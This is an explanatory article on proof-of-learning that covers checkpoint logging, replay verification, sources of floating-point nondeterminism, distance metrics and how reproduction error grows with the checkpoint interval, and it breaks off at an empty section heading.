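# How Reproduction Error Grows with the Checkpoint Interval in Proof-of-Learning

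## How a training run is recorded and replayed

Proof-of-learning is a protocol for showing that a neural network came from the training run its owner describes. The party that trained the model, the prover, saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and records the data and settings used. A second party, the verifier, later re-executes parts of the run and compares the results with the saved copies. The verifier must allow for small differences, because re-execution on real hardware often produces slightly different weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the protocol and tested it on image classifiers.

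### Training in brief

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch, which is a small group of examples from the training data, and uses a loss function to measure how wrong the network's outputs on those examples are. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and moves the weights the other way:

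new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each weight update. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Many training programs also carry quantities from one step to the next, called the optimiser state. With momentum, for instance, the program keeps a decaying sum of earlier gradients and moves the weights along that sum instead of along the latest gradient alone. Two runs with the same weights and the same next batch will still take different steps if their optimiser states differ.

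In one of their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With 128 images to a batch, an epoch has 390 steps, so their 200-epoch run has 78,000 steps.

### Two uses

The first use is settling disputes over ownership. After a model is leaked or stolen, two parties claim to have trained it, and a court or other arbiter has to decide between them. The protocol assumes that the thief has the final weights, the architecture, the training data and the settings, but not the sequence of intermediate weights that training produced. A companion post, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), describes these intermediate weights as secret information that only the honest trainer holds, since training is too noisy for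 anyone to guess them in advance.

The second use is outsourced training. A model owner spreads the work over other people's machines, and some of those workers may return wrong results, either because of a hardware fault or on purpose. Here the worker is the prover and the model owner is the verifier.

For both uses, the check must take less computation than training the model again, or the verifier might as well retrain it. The check must also work when the verifier's hardware differs from the prover's, which will often be the case when they don't share a data centre.

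### What the prover logs

The prover trains as usual and logs four things. Every k steps, it saves a checkpoint of the weights; k is the checkpoint interval, and the k steps between two neighbouring checkpoints form a segment. For every step, the prover records which training examples were in the batch and a signature of those examples, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. It also records the settings, such as the learning rate at each step and the type of optimiser.

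The team released its code under the same title as the paper, and the code settles a detail that the paper's algorithm leaves loose. Each checkpoint in *Proof-of-Learning* holds the optimiser state and the position in the learning-rate schedule as well as the weights. The CIFAR-10 runs use momentum, so weights alone would not do: a verifier who restarted with the momentum at zero would take different steps from the prover even on perfect hardware. (The code is also simpler than the paper in one respect. It stores a single fingerprint for the dataset, where the paper asks for one per batch.)

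When training ends, the prover encrypts the record with the verifier's public key, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief who copies the published file can't read it or claim to have published it first. A prover whose data are private may hold the examples back until the verifier asks for them. The signatures matter most in that case, because they stop a dishonest prover from waiting to see which steps the verifier picks and then making up data to fit them.

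### What the verifier checks

The verifier first checks the starting weights. Without that check, a thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization. The prover therefore has to name the distribution that the starting weights were drawn from, choosing from a public list of standard ones. The verifier then runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer of the network to see whether its weights plausibly came from that distribution. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, at least one layer failed the test after an average of seven training steps on ResNet-20, and after a single step on ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. At that point both networks were still classifying images barely better than chance. If the prover started from a pre-trained model instead, it must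 also supply a valid record for that model, and so on back to a random start.

Next, the verifier measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and picks the Q segments with the largest distances in each epoch. It sets Q according to how much computation it can perform.

For each segment it picked, the verifier confirms that the data match their signature and loads the first checkpoint. It then replays the segment by running its k steps with the recorded batches and settings, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the checkpoint the prover saved at the end of the segment. It accepts the segment if this distance is at most the tolerance, δ, which has to be large enough to allow for hardware noise in an honest run. If any segment's distance exceeds δ, the verifier rejects the whole record.

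Each replay starts from a saved checkpoint, so error from one replay does not carry over into the next. This is the reason for saving intermediate weights. A verifier with only the starting and final weights would have to replay all 78,000 steps in one run, and Jia and colleagues report that training on different GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most neural-network training) can lead to vastly different final weights, even with the same starting weights and batch order.

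### Why the largest updates

In proof-of-learning, the verifier checks the largest changes first instead of taking a random sample, which is the usual way to audit a long record. The rationale is that honest training steps tend to be small, because large ones overshoot. A forger who wants to save work has to make the same overall change in fewer steps or jump over part of it, and either shortcut should leave unusually large changes in the record.

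They tried this on one forgery that takes little compute. The forger trains the stolen model for one more epoch, which produces a genuine record, but its starting point fails the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. To get a starting point that passes, the forger also briefly trains a new network from random weights, then joins the two records. Every step is genuine except the one at the join, where the weights jump from those of the new network to those of the stolen one.

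Jia and colleagues built such records with a checkpoint at every step and measured the leap. It was far larger than any legitimate update and about as large as the distance between two independently trained models. A verifier who replays only the largest update of each epoch would therefore find it by replaying 200 of the 78,000 steps. A verifier who replays 200 steps at random would find it with a probability of only 1 in 390, because this forgery has exactly one bad step. Random picks would do much better against a record with false steps scattered throughout.

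The proof-of-learning paper acknowledges a weakness in this rule. A forger who knows Q can train for Q steps in every epoch with an enormous learning rate. Those steps are genuine and replay correctly, but they take up all Q checks, so the verifier never checks the join. The paper proposes a larger Q, additional random checks, or periodic tests of the model's accuracy, which such large steps would probably ruin. Its advice to check the top one or two updates per epoch is based on the forgeries it tested, and better ones have since been found. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying scientific training runs that borrows the replay idea, cites later work in which adversaries built passing records with less computation than honest training.

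The rule also depends on the checkpoint interval. A checkpoint at every step gives the verifier 390 updates per epoch to rank. If there is only one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch is a single segment, so there is nothing to rank and even Q = 1 means replaying the entire run. With a long interval, the verifier also sees only the net change over each segment, so it can't tell one unusually large step from many ordinary ones until it replays them.

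### Why an honest replay gives different bits

The record fixes the batches and the settings. If the prover also records the random seeds (the numbers that start off a program's random choices), the replay repeats the deliberate random choices too, and any remaining differences from the original run come from the arithmetic.

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the consequences with a toy format that keeps three decimal digits. Adding 1230, 4 and 4 in this format means rounding each result to the nearest number with three significant digits. The exact total is 1238.

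| Order | First addition | Second addition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1230 + 4) + 4 | 1234, rounds to 1230 | 1234, rounds to 1230 | 1230 |
| 1230 + (4 + 4) | 8, exact | 1238, rounds to 1240 | 1240 |

In the first order, each 4 is too small to change the last digit the format keeps, so rounding removes both. In the second order, the 4s are added to each other before the large number, and their sum is big enough to change that digit. Both answers follow the rounding rule exactly, so neither is a mistake.

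Real formats keep more digits, so the effect is smaller, but it is still easy to produce. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran the same parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor, using a format with about sixteen significant digits. They got five different totals, which all agreed in the first fifteen digits. When they fixed the order of the additions, all ten totals were identical. Neural-network training usually uses about seven digits or fewer, so its totals begin to differ at a much earlier digit.

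A training step contains many long sums, and a GPU splits each one among parallel threads. The order of the additions can then change for several reasons.

The first is timing. Some GPU routines use an atomic add, an instruction that lets each group of threads add its partial result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware ensures that every result is added, but the order depends on which group finishes first, which varies from run to run. NVIDIA's slides *Determinism in Deep Learning* show this happening in the gradients of a convolution, the basic operation of image networks such as ResNet. *Odds and Ends*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's neural-network library cuDNN, lists the routines that may give different bits on the same type of GPU, including several that compute gradients for convolution and pooling layers.

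Some GPU operations give exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time, and notes that running a language model forward, from input to output, normally involves no atomic adds. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradients and can be nondeterministic even when the forward pass is not. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), from the documentation of a widely used training library, lists four implementations of attention, the central operation of language models. All four are deterministic in the forward pass, but three are nondeterministic by default in the backward pass. The amount of noise in a replay therefore depends on which operations the network uses.

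The choice of algorithm is another source of variation. Several algorithms can compute a convolution, and each adds the numbers in its own order. cuDNN can optionally time the candidates at the start of a run and keep the fastest. The timings fluctuate a little, so two runs on the same machine may use different algorithms.

Results also depend on the hardware. NVIDIA does not guarantee that any cuDNN routine will produce identical bits across two generations of its GPUs. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the libraries choose among routines partly by the type of GPU, and the matrix-multiplication units of different generations round intermediate results differently. Software settings can force deterministic operations, often with some loss of speed, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*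 (2024) points out that they work only within one GPU architecture. A prover and a verifier with different kinds of GPU will get different bits even if both turn these settings on.

This noise rules out the simplest check, comparing fingerprints of the weights. A single different bit gives a completely different fingerprint, so an honest replay would fail. Jia and colleagues considered using fingerprints to save storage but rejected them for this reason. The verifier has to measure a distance instead, which requires the full weights at both ends of the segment.

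Checkpoints take up space because each one stores the full weights. On the ResNet-20 run, a checkpoint at every step means saving about 78,000 copies of the network, while one checkpoint per epoch means saving about 200. But with one checkpoint per epoch, each replay runs for 390 steps instead of one. After the first step, the verifier's weights may differ from the prover's only in their last digits. The verifier then computes the second gradient from those slightly different weights, which adds new rounding error, and the same happens at every step until the next checkpoint. If the difference is too large by then, the verifier can no longer tell an honest replay from a forged record, which limits how far apart the checkpoints can be.

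## What reproduction error measures

Write W(t) and W(t+k) for the weights the prover saved at the start and end of a segment, and W′(t+k) for the weights the verifier's replay reaches. The reproduction error of the segment is the distance between the two end points:

ε(t) = d(W(t+k), W′(t+k))

Here d measures the distance between two lists of weights. Jia and colleagues do not specify d in the definition, and they report results for four choices. The choice matters because the same two lists can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

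### Four distances

Three of the four start by subtracting one list from the other, weight by weight.

- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the differences, ignoring their signs.
- ℓ2 squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root. This is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to as many as there are weights.
- ℓ∞ is the size of the single largest difference.
- One minus cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow from the origin and depends only on the angle between the arrows. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

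*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), a paper on attacks against the protocol, puts the size of ResNet-20 at 270,000 weights. Here are two made-up errors on a network of that size:

| Distance | Every weight off by 0.001 | One weight off by 0.52 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 270 | 0.52 |
| ℓ2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 | 0.52 |

These two errors have the same ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm is about 500 times larger for the error spread over the whole network, while the ℓ∞ norm is about 500 times larger for the error in one weight. Rounding noise should look more like the spread-out error, since a difference in one layer's output soon affects the gradients of all the others. Of the three norms, ℓ∞ is therefore the best at detecting a change to a few weights, and ℓ1 is the worst.

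Cosine similarity has two weaknesses here. It doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every weight leaves it unchanged. It also compares the weights rather than the updates, and the weights change little over a short segment. Suppose a network has two weights, starting at (10, 0). If the replay ends at (10, 0.1) and the saved checkpoint is (10, −0.1), the two updates point in opposite directions. But the angle between the two sets of final weights is only about one degree, and one minus their cosine similarity is 0.0002. To compare the directions of the updates, the verifier would have to subtract the starting weights first.

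One minus cosine similarity also shrinks faster than the other distances as the error gets smaller. For small angles it is proportional to the square of the angle, so an error one tenth as large gives a value about one hundredth as large. A very small value therefore doesn't mean that the replay was more accurate than the other distances suggest.

### The reference distance

An ℓ2 error of 0.52 means little without a reference distance. Jia and colleagues use d_ref, the average distance between the final weights of two models trained separately to completion. The two runs share an architecture, a dataset and a method for drawing the starting weights, but each has its own starting weights and batch order. Two models about d_ref apart could have come from two parties working independently, so they take d_ref as the upper limit for any tolerance.

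They measured it for both of their networks:

| Distance | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 27,204.55 | 189,093.15 |
| ℓ2 | 71.431 | 58.17 |
| ℓ∞ | 2.678 | 0.898 |
| One minus cosine similarity | 0.83 | 0.847 |

Dividing the ℓ1 value for ResNet-20 by its 270,000 weights gives an average difference of about 0.1 per weight between two independently trained copies. The largest single difference is about 27 times that. ResNet-50's ℓ1 reference distance is seven times larger because it has far more weights, but each weight differs by less on average, and its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ values are smaller. A verifier therefore has to measure the reference distance again for each architecture and dataset.

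The ℓ∞ values are also much less stable, as expected for a measure that depends on a single weight out of hundreds of thousands or millions. Their reported spread is about 10% of the value for ResNet-20 and 15% for ResNet-50, compared with 0.3% or less for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

The normalised reproduction error is the largest reproduction error over all of a run's segments, divided by the reference distance:

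normalised error = max over t of ε(t) / d_ref

Both distances must use the same metric, such as ℓ2. A value near 0 means that every replay ended close to its checkpoint, and a value near 1 means that at least one replay ended about as far from its checkpoint as an unrelated model would be. The value can exceed 1 because d_ref is an average.

For ResNet-20, multiplying by 71.431 turns a normalised error back into an ℓ2 distance:

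| Normalised error | ℓ2 distance | Error per weight, if spread evenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.00014 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.014 |
| 0.955 | 68.2 | 0.13 |

The lowest row was measured by replaying a single step, and the highest by replaying the entire run. The middle row is only for scale. Jia and colleagues round to three decimal places, so their 0.001 could correspond to any ℓ2 distance from about 0.04 to 0.11.

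### Error relative to the segment's movement

The reference distance, d_ref, is the distance between two networks trained for 78,000 steps from different random starts. A segment of one step, or even a hundred, usually moves the weights much less than that. If a segment moves the weights by only a small fraction of d_ref, the saved checkpoint can be badly wrong and the normalised error will still be tiny.

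The segment-relative error avoids this by dividing by how far the replay itself moved:

segment-relative error = d(W(t+k), W′(t+k)) / d(W(t), W′(t+k))

*SciCheck* uses this measure for its replays.

In a made-up segment of ResNet-20 training, with all distances in ℓ2, the replay moves the weights by 0.10 and ends 0.07 away from the saved checkpoint. Dividing this raw error by d_ref gives a normalised error of 0.07 / 71.431, or about 0.001, which looks negligible. Dividing it by the segment's own movement gives a segment-relative error of 0.07 / 0.10, or 0.7. If the replay had moved the weights by 7 with the same raw error, the segment-relative error would be 0.01 and the normalised error would be unchanged.

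Different errors can produce the same ratio of 0.7. Suppose the replay is a walk of 0.10 to the east. If the saved checkpoint lies only 0.03 east of the start, the prover's update has the right direction but less than a third of the right length. If the checkpoint instead lies 0.07 north of where the replay ended, the prover's update is somewhat too long and points 35 degrees north of east.

A segment-relative error of 1 means that the saved checkpoint is as far from the replay's endpoint as that endpoint is from the starting weights. The simplest way for a forger to produce this error is to skip training and save the same weights at the start and end of the segment. An error of 1 does not prove that the weights stayed the same, because an update in the same direction as the replay's but twice as long also gives 1, as does one of the same length turned by 60 degrees. An update of the same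 length in the opposite direction gives 2.

Dividing the error by movement also gives a bound on the angle between the prover's update and the replayed update. The angle is less than 90 degrees if the segment-relative error is below 1, at most 44 degrees if it is 0.7, and at most 6 degrees if it is 0.1.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* makes direction central to its criticism of a fixed ℓ2 tolerance. Training converges despite hardware noise, so honest noise probably does little to turn updates away from the direction of training. The paper argues that ℓ2 misses this because it compares only magnitudes. That overstates ℓ2's limitation, since turning an update changes where it ends and therefore the ℓ2 distance. But a tolerance that is large compared with the updates can accept very different directions. If the tolerance is 0.1, two updates of length 0.04 can point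 in opposite directions and still pass, because they end only 0.08 apart.

The paper proves that scaling the tolerance to the updates fixes this, because for any angle the verifier chooses, some fraction α keeps the two updates within that angle. The error must be less than α times the length of the shorter update, either the prover's or the replayed one. This differs slightly from dividing by the replay's movement alone. If a forger saves the same weights twice, the forger's update has length zero, so no value of α would let the segment pass under the paper's rule.

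Segment-relative error is divided by the net distance from the segment's start to its end, which can be small even when the individual steps are large, because they can partly cancel. This distance also tends to shrink late in training as the learning rate falls. If the noise doesn't shrink in proportion, an honestly trained segment will have a larger segment-relative error even though its replay was no less accurate than before.

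### Distance is not behaviour

All of these measures compare weights, and networks with very different weights can behave identically. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a number from the input, and the output is a weighted sum of these numbers. Unit A has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and unit B has −2 and 1. Swapping the two units along with their weights doesn't change the sum, so the output is the same for every input. But the list of weights, with incoming weights first, changes from (1, −2, 3, 1) to (−2, 1, 1, 3). The ℓ2 distance between these lists is 5.1, more than the ℓ2 norm of either list (3.9), and one minus their cosine similarity is 0.87.

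Large networks have a huge number of such reorderings, and these affect the reference distance. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025), a study of how small disturbances change training, cites earlier findings that independently trained networks can lie in the same low-loss region once their units are reordered to match. Some of the distance of 71.4 between two ResNet-20s may therefore come from the order of their units rather than from differences in what they learned.

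This does little harm to the replay check. The verifier starts from the prover's own checkpoint, where the units are already in the prover's order, and an honest replay of a short segment should not reorder them. If the next checkpoint held the same network with its units reordered, the recorded steps would not produce it, and the verifier would be right to reject it.

Conversely, a small change in the weights can have a large effect. The last layer of ResNet-20 produces a score for each of the ten classes, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Each score includes a bias, a constant that training adjusts along with the other weights. Raising the bias for one class by 5 makes the network pick that class for every image where it was previously behind by less than 5 points. The ℓ2 distance is 5, which is 0.07 of the reference distance. The corresponding ratio is 0.0002 for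 ℓ1 and 1.9 for ℓ∞, so a verifier using ℓ∞ would catch the change easily. But ℓ∞ would not catch every harmful change, because a change spread over many weights can also alter a network's outputs while keeping each individual difference small.

Kwok and colleagues compared weight distance with measures more closely tied to a network's behaviour. One is the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between two sets of weights, above the level expected from its values at the two ends. Another compares the outputs of the networks' intermediate layers. They found that ℓ2 distance and the loss barrier were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general. They also found that changing a single weight early in training could make two otherwise identical runs diverge, so a difference too small to affect behaviour now may still matter after more training.

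The verifier should compare weights rather than behaviour, because it needs to know whether the particular steps the prover claims lead from one checkpoint to the next. Behaviour can't establish this, since a stolen copy behaves exactly like the original and many models trained in other ways would behave much like it. A small reproduction error is evidence that the prover carried out the steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the saved and replayed networks would give the same answers.

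### The largest error in a run

The normalised error uses the largest error because the verifier rejects the whole record if any segment it checks has an error over the tolerance. An honest prover therefore needs a tolerance that covers the worst segment, and an average would understate that segment's error.

The maximum error tends to grow with the number of segments, because adding a segment can raise the maximum but never lower it. Suppose that one honest segment in 1,000 has an error above some level, independently of the others. The chance that the maximum exceeds that level is 0.1% for one segment, 18% for 200 segments and practically 100% for 78,000. The chance rises even though the hardware is no noisier, because more segments give more chances for a rare large error.

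Real segments are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern. Jia and colleagues assume that the noise has the same distribution at every step, which *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* calls an oversimplification. If some parts of training are noisier than others, the maximum depends mostly on the noisiest part, and it may rise sharply when the verifier first checks a segment from that part.

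Reporting the worst replay affects any comparison between checkpoint intervals. On the ResNet-20 run, the normalised error at k = 1 is the largest from 78,000 short replays, while at k = 78,000 it is the error of one long replay. With more replays, an unusually large error is more likely, so the rise in normalised error with interval length probably understates how much the error of a typical segment grows.

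## Measured error at short and long intervals

Jia and colleagues measured the reproduction error at a range of checkpoint intervals but reported numbers only for the shortest, with a checkpoint at every step, and the longest, with no checkpoints between the start and end of the run. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, both for 78,000 steps with the same batch size. Every replay used the same starting weights, batch order, architecture and settings as the original run. For each interval, they replayed every segment of the run and compared the largest error with d_ref.

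These are the normalised errors that Jia and colleagues report, with their spread:

| Distance | ResNet-20, k = 1 | ResNet-20, k = 78,000 | ResNet-50, k = 1 | ResNet-50, k = 78,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.974 ± 0.004 | 0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.903 ± 0.002 |
| ℓ2 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.955 ± 0.004 | 0.002 ± 0.002 | 0.815 ± 0.002 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.769 ± 0.052 | 0.004 ± 0.004 | 0.532 ± 0.07 |
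| One minus cosine similarity | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.914 ± 0.007 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.383 ± 0.002 |

Replaying one step gives an error close to zero for both networks. Replaying all 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run gives weights almost as far from the original as those of an unrelated network. A verifier who wanted to check that run in a single replay would need an ℓ2 tolerance above 68.2 to accept an honest prover and below 71.4 to reject an unrelated network. (The released code lets a batch run across the boundary between two epochs, so 200 epochs come to 78,125 steps. The paper counts 78,000.)

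### Replaying one step

The zeros in the cosine row come from rounding and don't mean that the replay was exact. ResNet-20's weight vector has an ℓ2 length of about 55, calculated from the ℓ2 and cosine reference distances by assuming that the two reference networks' weight vectors are equally long. An ℓ2 error of 0.071, or 0.001 of the reference distance, can rotate a vector of that length by at most 0.07 degrees. One minus the cosine of that angle, divided by the reference value of 0.83, is about one millionth, which rounds to zero.

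An error of 0.071 is surprisingly large for a single step. It is about 0.1% of the length of the weights, but 32-bit floating point keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding should cause a far smaller error after one step. The size may be partly because 0.071 is the largest error in 78,000 replays. Two features of the set-up may also contribute.

The first is the format of the saved checkpoints. Jia and colleagues write that they convert the weights to 16-bit numbers when saving them, which halves the storage, and that this adds minimal error. They give no figure, but a 16-bit number keeps 11 binary digits, so rounding changes a weight by at most one part in 2,048. Rounding at both ends of a one-step segment could therefore add at most 0.054 to ResNet-20's ℓ2 error, or 0.0008 of d_ref, and would typically add about a quarter of that.

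Random choices during training may also add to the error. The training script that Jia and colleagues released neither sets nor saves a random seed. If the run used random crops or flips of the images, as is common with CIFAR, the replay would draw different ones, and the difference would count as reproduction error. The paper suggests that random-number generators whose output depends only on the seed could remove most or all of the noise. That could be true only if random draws caused most of the noise, because such a generator doesn't change the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

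So the one-step figures may not measure hardware noise alone. They are still useful to a verifier who replays the run with the same software, because the tolerance must cover the total difference, whatever its source.

### Replaying the whole run

Multiplying the normalised errors by the reference distances shows how far each whole-run replay ended from the original:

| Measure | ResNet-20, replay | ResNet-20, unrelated network | ResNet-50, replay | ResNet-50, unrelated network |
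| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 distance | 68.2 | 71.4 | 47.4 | 58.2 |
| Largest difference in one weight | 2.06 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Angle between the lists of weights | 76° | 80° | 48° | 81° |

The angles come from the cosine values. The angle between ResNet-20's replay and the original is almost as large as that between an unrelated network and the original. The angle is much smaller for ResNet-50's replay, even though its printed one-step errors are at least as large as ResNet-20's.

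An error below d_ref doesn't show that ResNet-50's replay was still partly following the original run. The two reference networks have different starting weights and batch orders, while a replay shares both with the original. A replay could stop following the original early on and still end up closer than d_ref because the two runs began from the same weights and training didn't remove every trace of them.

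A control experiment could separate these explanations by training two networks from the same starting weights but with different batch orders, then measuring the distance between them. If that distance were also about 0.8 of d_ref for ResNet-50, the replay would be no closer to the original than a run that shared only its starting weights. Jia and colleagues don't report such a distance. The whole-run errors therefore show that the replay failed to reproduce the final weights, but not when during training it moved far from the original.

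### Intervals between the extremes

A prover choosing a checkpoint interval needs to know how quickly the error rises as the interval grows from one step to 78,000. Jia and colleagues plot normalised error against the interval, k, for both networks, but neither their paper nor their code release lists the plotted values.

The main finding from the plots is that saving roughly one checkpoint per epoch keeps the reproduction error substantially below its value over the whole run. Many training programs already save checkpoints that often, so that they can resume after an interruption or go back to the most accurate version of the model.

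The text also implies a rough upper limit for ResNet-20. Jia and colleagues report that one checkpoint per epoch did better than replaying the whole run with deterministic library settings, which gave an ℓ2 error of 0.569. If "better" refers to the error, then the error at k = 390 was below 0.569, or below 40.6 before dividing by d_ref, but the true value could be 0.5 or 0.01. The text gives no comparable limit for ResNet-50. Its whole-run error is 0.815 in ℓ2 and 0.383 in cosine, both already below 1, so knowing that the one-epoch error is well below 1 rules out little.

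These few numbers can still test simple rules for how the error grows. Suppose that ResNet-20's error starts at 0.001 for one step:

| Growth rule | Error at k = 390 | Error at k = 78,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to the square root of k | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Proportional to k | 0.39 | 78 |
| Reported by Jia and colleagues (ℓ2) | below 0.569 | 0.955 |

Both rules are consistent with the limit at one epoch. Independent noise would produce square-root growth if each step pushed the weights in a random direction and nothing magnified earlier errors. Square-root growth falls well short of the whole-run value, reaching only 0.56 even if it starts at 0.002, the top of the reported spread. The shortfall would be larger for a typical step, because the k = 1 figure is the worst in the run.

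Proportional growth would be too fast, reaching 0.955 after about 955 steps, or two and a half epochs. It would then have to level off, because trained networks of the same design don't usually end up much further apart than d_ref. The error must therefore grow faster than the square root of k over at least part of the range. The printed figures don't show where this happens, or whether the error at one epoch is closer to 0.02 or 0.39.

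Someone with enough computing power could fill in the missing values. The training script that Jia and colleagues released lets the user set the checkpoint interval, which defaults to 100 steps. The verification script can measure all four distances, and it replays every segment if the user sets Q to zero. Each point on the curve would take about as much computation as the training run, because the segments together cover every step once. One training run that saves a checkpoint at every step would be enough for all the points, since replays over longer intervals can skip the checkpoints in between.

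The replay would need the same number of GPUs as the original run, or an adjusted batch size setting. The training script multiplies the batch size by the number of GPUs, so changing only the number of GPUs would divide the recorded examples into different batches.

### Deterministic library settings

Jia and colleagues tested whether PyTorch's deterministic settings would make a whole-run replay accurate enough to do without intermediate checkpoints. These are the normalised errors at k = 78,000:

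| Distance | ResNet-20, default | ResNet-20, deterministic | ResNet-50, default | ResNet-50, deterministic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| ℓ2 | 0.955 | 0.569 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.769 | 0.307 | 0.532 | 0.51 |
| One minus cosine similarity | 0.914 | 0.46 | 0.383 | 0.384 |

For ResNet-20, the cosine error fell by half, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 errors by about 40%, and the ℓ∞ error by 60%, though Jia and colleagues describe the overall result as a drop to half. ResNet-50 showed no improvement, since the small change in its ℓ∞ error is within the reported spread. They suggest that the main source of randomness in ResNet-50 lay outside the operations that PyTorch's settings covered. The settings also made training require much more computation and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

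If every operation were deterministic, a replay on the same type of GPU with the same random choices would have zero error. The measured error was 0.569, so something still varied between the two runs. It could have been an operation without a deterministic version, a random choice that the replay didn't repeat, or a difference in hardware. The cause is hard to trace because the paper's description of the set-up doesn't name the GPUs and the released training script has no option for deterministic settings.

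The code release specifies PyTorch 1.6, which came out in 2020, so the result also applies to an old library. It shows that the settings available then were not enough to make training bitwise reproducible for these two networks, but it doesn't rule out achieving this with tighter control over the software and hardware.

The comparison that favours one checkpoint per epoch sets default operations at k = 390 against deterministic operations at k = 78,000, so it changes both the type of operations and the interval. It is fair for a prover choosing between the two remedies. It doesn't show how much deterministic operations would help a prover who also saves a checkpoint every epoch, because Jia and colleagues report no deterministic errors at that interval.

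### The learning rate

Jia and colleagues also varied the learning rate while holding the interval at 12 steps. The normalised error changed little at rates well below 1, but rose sharply when the rate was 1. They suggest that such a large rate makes training unstable, so a tiny difference can lead to different weights within a few steps. They give these values only in plots.

A learning rate of 1 is effectively even larger if the test used the momentum setting in the released code. That setting keeps 90% of the accumulated gradient from one step to the next, so if the gradient stays the same for many steps, each step eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum.

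It is less clear why the error stayed flat at lower rates. Each step multiplies the gradient, including any noise in it, by the learning rate. If this noise were the main source of error, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 should cut the error to about a tenth. The errors may all have been too small compared with d_ref for the differences to show. Or much of the error may have come from a source that doesn't depend on the learning rate, such as rounding the saved weights to 16 bits.

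The explanation matters because the learning rate falls during training. In the code from Jia and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 rate drops to a tenth of its starting value after epoch 100 and to a hundredth after epoch 150. The CIFAR-100 rate drops to a fifth of its previous value after each of epochs 60, 120 and 160, ending at 1/125 of its starting value. If late CIFAR-10 updates were a hundred times smaller and the error stayed the same, the segment-relative error would be a hundred times larger.

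The normalised error would not change, so the learning-rate test gives a prover some reassurance about tolerances based on d_ref at k = 12, as long as training is stable. The test doesn't show that replays stay accurate relative to the size of the updates, or that the learning rate remains unimportant over hundreds of steps.

### Replays of language models

The ResNet measurements come from small image classifiers. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud applied replay to a language model in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They wanted to verify which data a developer had used for training, so they looked for data that had been secretly added or left out, as well as invented checkpoints.

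They trained GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million weights, on four NVIDIA A40 GPUs. The run had 18,000 steps, with about 490,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then gradually fell to a tenth of its peak.

In one experiment, the researchers changed only the 1st, 10th or 18th segment of the run. They added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more data from a collection of computer code. They then replayed the segments, measured the distance between the saved and replayed weights, and compared the results with honest training. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

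Choi and colleagues replay 1,000-step segments from near the start, middle and end of a transformer's training, but they show the distances only in a plot. The segments are all the same length, so differences in distance can reflect the stage of training or the added data, but not the length of the replay.

They judge a replay on a different scale from the ResNet results. Their test divides the reproduction error by the average of two distances, the replay's movement and the prover's claimed movement:

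d(W(t+k), W′(t+k)) / ½[d(W(t), W′(t+k)) + d(W(t), W(t+k))]

This ratio can't exceed 2, because the distance between two endpoints can't be greater than the sum of their distances from the starting point. A forger who saves the same weights at both ends of a segment scores exactly 2 on this ratio and 1 on the segment-relative measure. Without d_ref for GPT-2, even an exact value from this test could not be compared with the normalised errors for ResNet.

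Choi and colleagues also examined larger language models, with up to 1 billion weights, from the public Pythia collection. For these, they tested whether each checkpoint had an unusually low loss on the data the model had just seen. That test does not require replaying training, so it gives no reproduction errors for the larger models.

### Low precision and crash recovery

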